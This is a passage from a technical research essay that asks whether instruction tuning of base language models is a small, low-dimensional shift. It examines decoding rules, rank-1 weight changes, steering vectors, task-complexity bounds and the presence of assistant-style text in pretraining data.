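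- change the scores of 15 words by fixed amounts at every step, for example lowering "I" and "should";
- penalize any token that the response already contains.

Researchers compared responses from Llama-2-7B, with and without three rules that don't depend on the request, against those of the same model fine-tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,030 example conversations. A language model judged which response was better, so equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The base model won 2.4% of comparisons without the rules and 24.4% with them. The LIMA model is easier to match than a commercial chat model, and the researchers say that only one of the three responses they show is a good answer. Still, 24.4% is surprisingly high for three rules that don't take the request into account.

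The rule about 15 words shifts their scores by fixed amounts. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the final hidden state raises the score of each token $w$ by $\delta \cdot e_w$, where $e_w$ is that token's output vector. A single steering vector could therefore produce all 15 changes, though it would also change the scores of other words. The other two rules depend on what the model has already written, so no constant vector at the last layer can reproduce them.

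Dropping the 15-word rule lowered the win rate from 24.4% to 16.3%. Dropping the repetition rule lowered it to 14.3%, and dropping the end-token rule lowered it to 10.4%. The end-token rule, which affects when a response stops, was the most valuable, and Eriskii's trained vectors also struggled with when to stop.

### Rank-1 weight changes

A rank-1 change to a weight matrix $W$ adds the product of two vectors, $b$ and $a$. For an input $h$, the output becomes

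$$(W + b\,a^{\top})h = Wh + (a \cdot h)\,b$$

Each changed matrix therefore adds one fixed direction, $b$, in an amount that depends on the input. This is gated steering, with the gate computed only from the model's own activations. It is also close to the claim that a few directions are enough if their amounts can vary.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such changes on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights:

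| Test | Before | Rank-1 changes | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The changes involve parameters equal to less than 0.03% of the model's total, but they cover seven matrices in every layer, for 448 directions, each with its own gate. More importantly, the starting model is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model that the paper calls the base model. The 73–90% therefore measures how far such a small change goes toward turning an assistant into a reasoning model, not a base model into an assistant.

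The learned directions also didn't work well as steering vectors. Ward and colleagues call their steering results inconclusive, because the effects were noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal activation strength, where the model tended to write "Wait". This may be because the gates contain much of what the model learned, or because the 448 changes only work together.

### Prompts and steering vectors as changes in belief

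Why do such different methods have similar effects? A base model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. URIAL makes a transcript of a helpful assistant seem likely, and a steering vector may raise the same belief without adding any text. Bigelow and colleagues give an exact formula for their log-odds account, where $c$ is a concept such as a persona:

$$\log \frac{p(c)}{1-p(c)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

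Here $b$ is the model's starting belief, $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Because $\alpha$ is above zero, each new example adds less than the one before.

The formula predicts how many examples steering can replace. With the invented values $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the model needs 36 examples without steering before the persona becomes as likely as not. It needs 16 at steering strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. In the actual experiments, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

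Some of Zhao and colleagues' results fit this account well. When they gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 the URIAL questions without answers, its score fell from 6.52 to 5.90. A list of questions looks like text that continues with more questions. Answers without questions gave 6.94, almost as good as the complete examples. Pairing each answer with the wrong question gave 5.04, perhaps because the text looks like a transcript of an assistant that ignores what people ask.

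The evidence covers fewer cases than the account claims to explain. The main tests used chat models, and the formula held only within a limited range of steering strengths. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. Testing the account on a base model would be easy, by measuring whether an assistant vector reduces the number of example dialogues the model needs to act like an assistant.

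Even if prompts and vectors shift the same belief, they support different conclusions. A prompt that works shows that the base model can behave this way without further training. It is little evidence that a constant shift is enough, because the prompt changes the activations differently at every token. A constant vector that works is direct evidence that a constant shift is enough. It is weaker evidence that the behavior came from pretraining, especially if gradient descent found the vector.

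### Information from the vector's training data

One objection is that a trained vector contains information from its training data, so the behavior may have come from there. We can ask how much information it could contain. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score $\delta$:

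$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program has to include any prompt, training data or adapter weights it needs. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers look for short programs that work. The length of the shortest one they find is an upper limit on the minimum.

They tested this on recent models whose training data is public. Without help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program that small can't teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. Reaching the best scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, took slightly over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. The shortest useful programs relied on prompts, longer ones on training with a small dataset,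 and the longest on adapters.

Steering vectors are less compact than they look by this measure. Storing one vector for each layer of Qwen3-4B-Base takes 92,160 numbers, or about 1.5 million bits at 16 bits each. The whole URIAL prompt takes about 3,000 bits if a model can compress text to 3 bits per token. But the vectors can't contain more information than the data and code that produced them, because a program could use that data and code to retrain them. At 3 bits per token, the 100 conversations in Eriskii's smallest run contain at most about 77,000 bits. That is enough to describe a style of conversation in some detail, but far too little to teach a model about the world.

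Hewitt and colleagues reply to the objection more directly by leaving the behavior out of the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on responses without the requests that prompted them, and the model won 43.3% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. The training data showed what good responses look like but not which response goes with which request. The untuned model already gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to a different request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. Fine-tuning on poems alone raised the win rate from 2.4% to 22.9%, and the model still wrote ordinary prose when asked a factual question. Fine-tuning on chess games gave a win rate of just 2.1%, so not all narrow data has this effect. These experiments changed all the weights, so they are evidence about where the behavior came from but not about whether the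 change is low-dimensional.

Three controls would help interpret results from trained vectors. Random vectors of the same length show whether the direction matters or any disturbance would have the same effect. This control is worth running even when a result looks convincing, because random directions recovered 60% of the gap in one gated reasoning experiment. A prompt-only baseline shows what the base model can do without trained parameters. Running the same training on a network with random weights shows whether pretraining matters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this with their own methods for Olmo3-7B. Their best GSM8K score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, and the corresponding IFEval scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. A network with no pretraining can apparently satisfy a quarter of IFEval's constraints, which is another reason not to treat a modest IFEval score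 as evidence of instruction following.

### A sufficient shift may differ from the actual change

Another objection is that a vector can produce the behavior without resembling what chat training did. This is almost certainly true in some cases. Example dialogues, three rules, fine-tuning on poems and trained vectors all make a base model follow instructions to some extent, and they can't all make the same change.

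Agreement on individual tokens doesn't settle whether chat training is superficial either. Lin and colleagues found that the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time, which they took as strong evidence that chat training is superficial. But, as in the crosscoder test, the base model only had to continue text the chat model had already written. Hewitt and colleagues add that a weak chess engine may play the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

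With URIAL and suitable settings, base Mistral-7B-v0.2 gives decent answers, but they get noticeably worse when the program samples from the full range of possible tokens. The chat model's answers barely change under the same sampling. Chat training evidently also made bad tokens less likely, a difference that doesn't show up in tests that always pick the most probable token.

If a small steering change makes the base model behave like an assistant, the base model seems to have already had most of what it needed, even if chat training changes the model in a different way. This is the usual reply, and it supports the argument about pretraining but not the stronger claim that chat training itself is a low-dimensional shift. It also doesn't apply to the backtracking result, where a direction found in the base model worked only in the tuned model.

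To support the stronger claim, researchers could subtract the vector from the chat model's activations and see whether the model stops acting like an assistant. If it doesn't, the vector is one way to produce the behavior, and the chat model uses another. They could also compare the steered base model with the chat model on behavior the vector wasn't chosen or trained to reproduce, such as second-turn replies, randomly sampled responses and mistakes on particular questions. A match on all of these would be hard to explain unless steering and chat training changed the base model in similar ways.

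### Assistant text in pretraining data

The most serious objection for recent models is that their pretraining data may already include assistant-style text. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes about 36 trillion tokens of pretraining data, including trillions that earlier Qwen models wrote "in different formats, including textbooks, question-answering, instructions, and code snippets". The developers also raised the share of synthetic data in the second stage of pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Base, the model Eriskii steered, is part of this family, so it had almost certainly seen a great deal of text in which a model answers questions and follows instructions.

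Qwen isn't unusual in this. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company that prepared Trinity's pretraining data generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, partly by turning web pages into question–answer pairs. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training, a stage before the usual chat training. Its data includes question–answer pairs written by an instruct model and multi-turn sessions in which a model works on programming tasks.

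A base model can be exposed to chat models' answers even when its developers leave out synthetic data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

This may show in how base models write. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares samples from the base Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Qwen3 wrote orderly numbered lists and kept a consistent persona, while Llama-3 often repeated generic definitions or echoed the prompt. The researchers call Qwen3 more "alignment-ready". Instruction data in pretraining would explain this, but so would other differences between the models, and the comparison is informal.

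One reply is that the objection concerns where the behavior came from, so it doesn't affect the result about the shift. Another is that older or cleaner models show some of the same effects. LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests it was given. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiment with OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers hadn't intentionally included instruction data. Training on responses alone gave a win rate of 43.7%, almost the same as for Llama-2. OLMo's web data may still have included some chatbot transcripts.

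Steering a base model with no chatbot text in its training data would be a much better control. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively "clean" for this reason, but outside researchers can't steer it because they don't have access to its activations. Models trained only on old books and newspapers are more practical. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several with public weights, including TypewriterLM (7 billion parameters, text up to 1913) and Talkie-1930 (13 billion parameters, text up to 1930). Both have instruction-tuned versions, so researchers could compute a mean base-to-chat difference or a contrast vector and add it to the corresponding base model.

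The choice of tuned version would matter. On text from before its cutoff, TypewriterLM's base model scores 1.235 bits per byte, where lower means better prediction. The version tuned on self-instruct data (instructions written by a language model) scores 1.227, while the one tuned on LIMA scores 1.958. Tuning on LIMA changed how the model predicts period text much more, so that version's average activation difference from the base model might contain a lot besides assistant behavior.

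If steering worked on such a model, it would be strong evidence that ordinary human writing is enough to prepare a model to act as an assistant. The vector could not come from modern conversations, or the first objection would return. A contrast vector computed within the base model would be the safest choice. Failure would be harder to interpret. It could mean that ordinary writing is not enough, or that these models are too weak, since they are small and were trained on far less text than Qwen3. Training two otherwise identical models, one on modern web text and one on the same text with all chatbot transcripts and instruction datasets removed, would separate those explanations but would cost much more.
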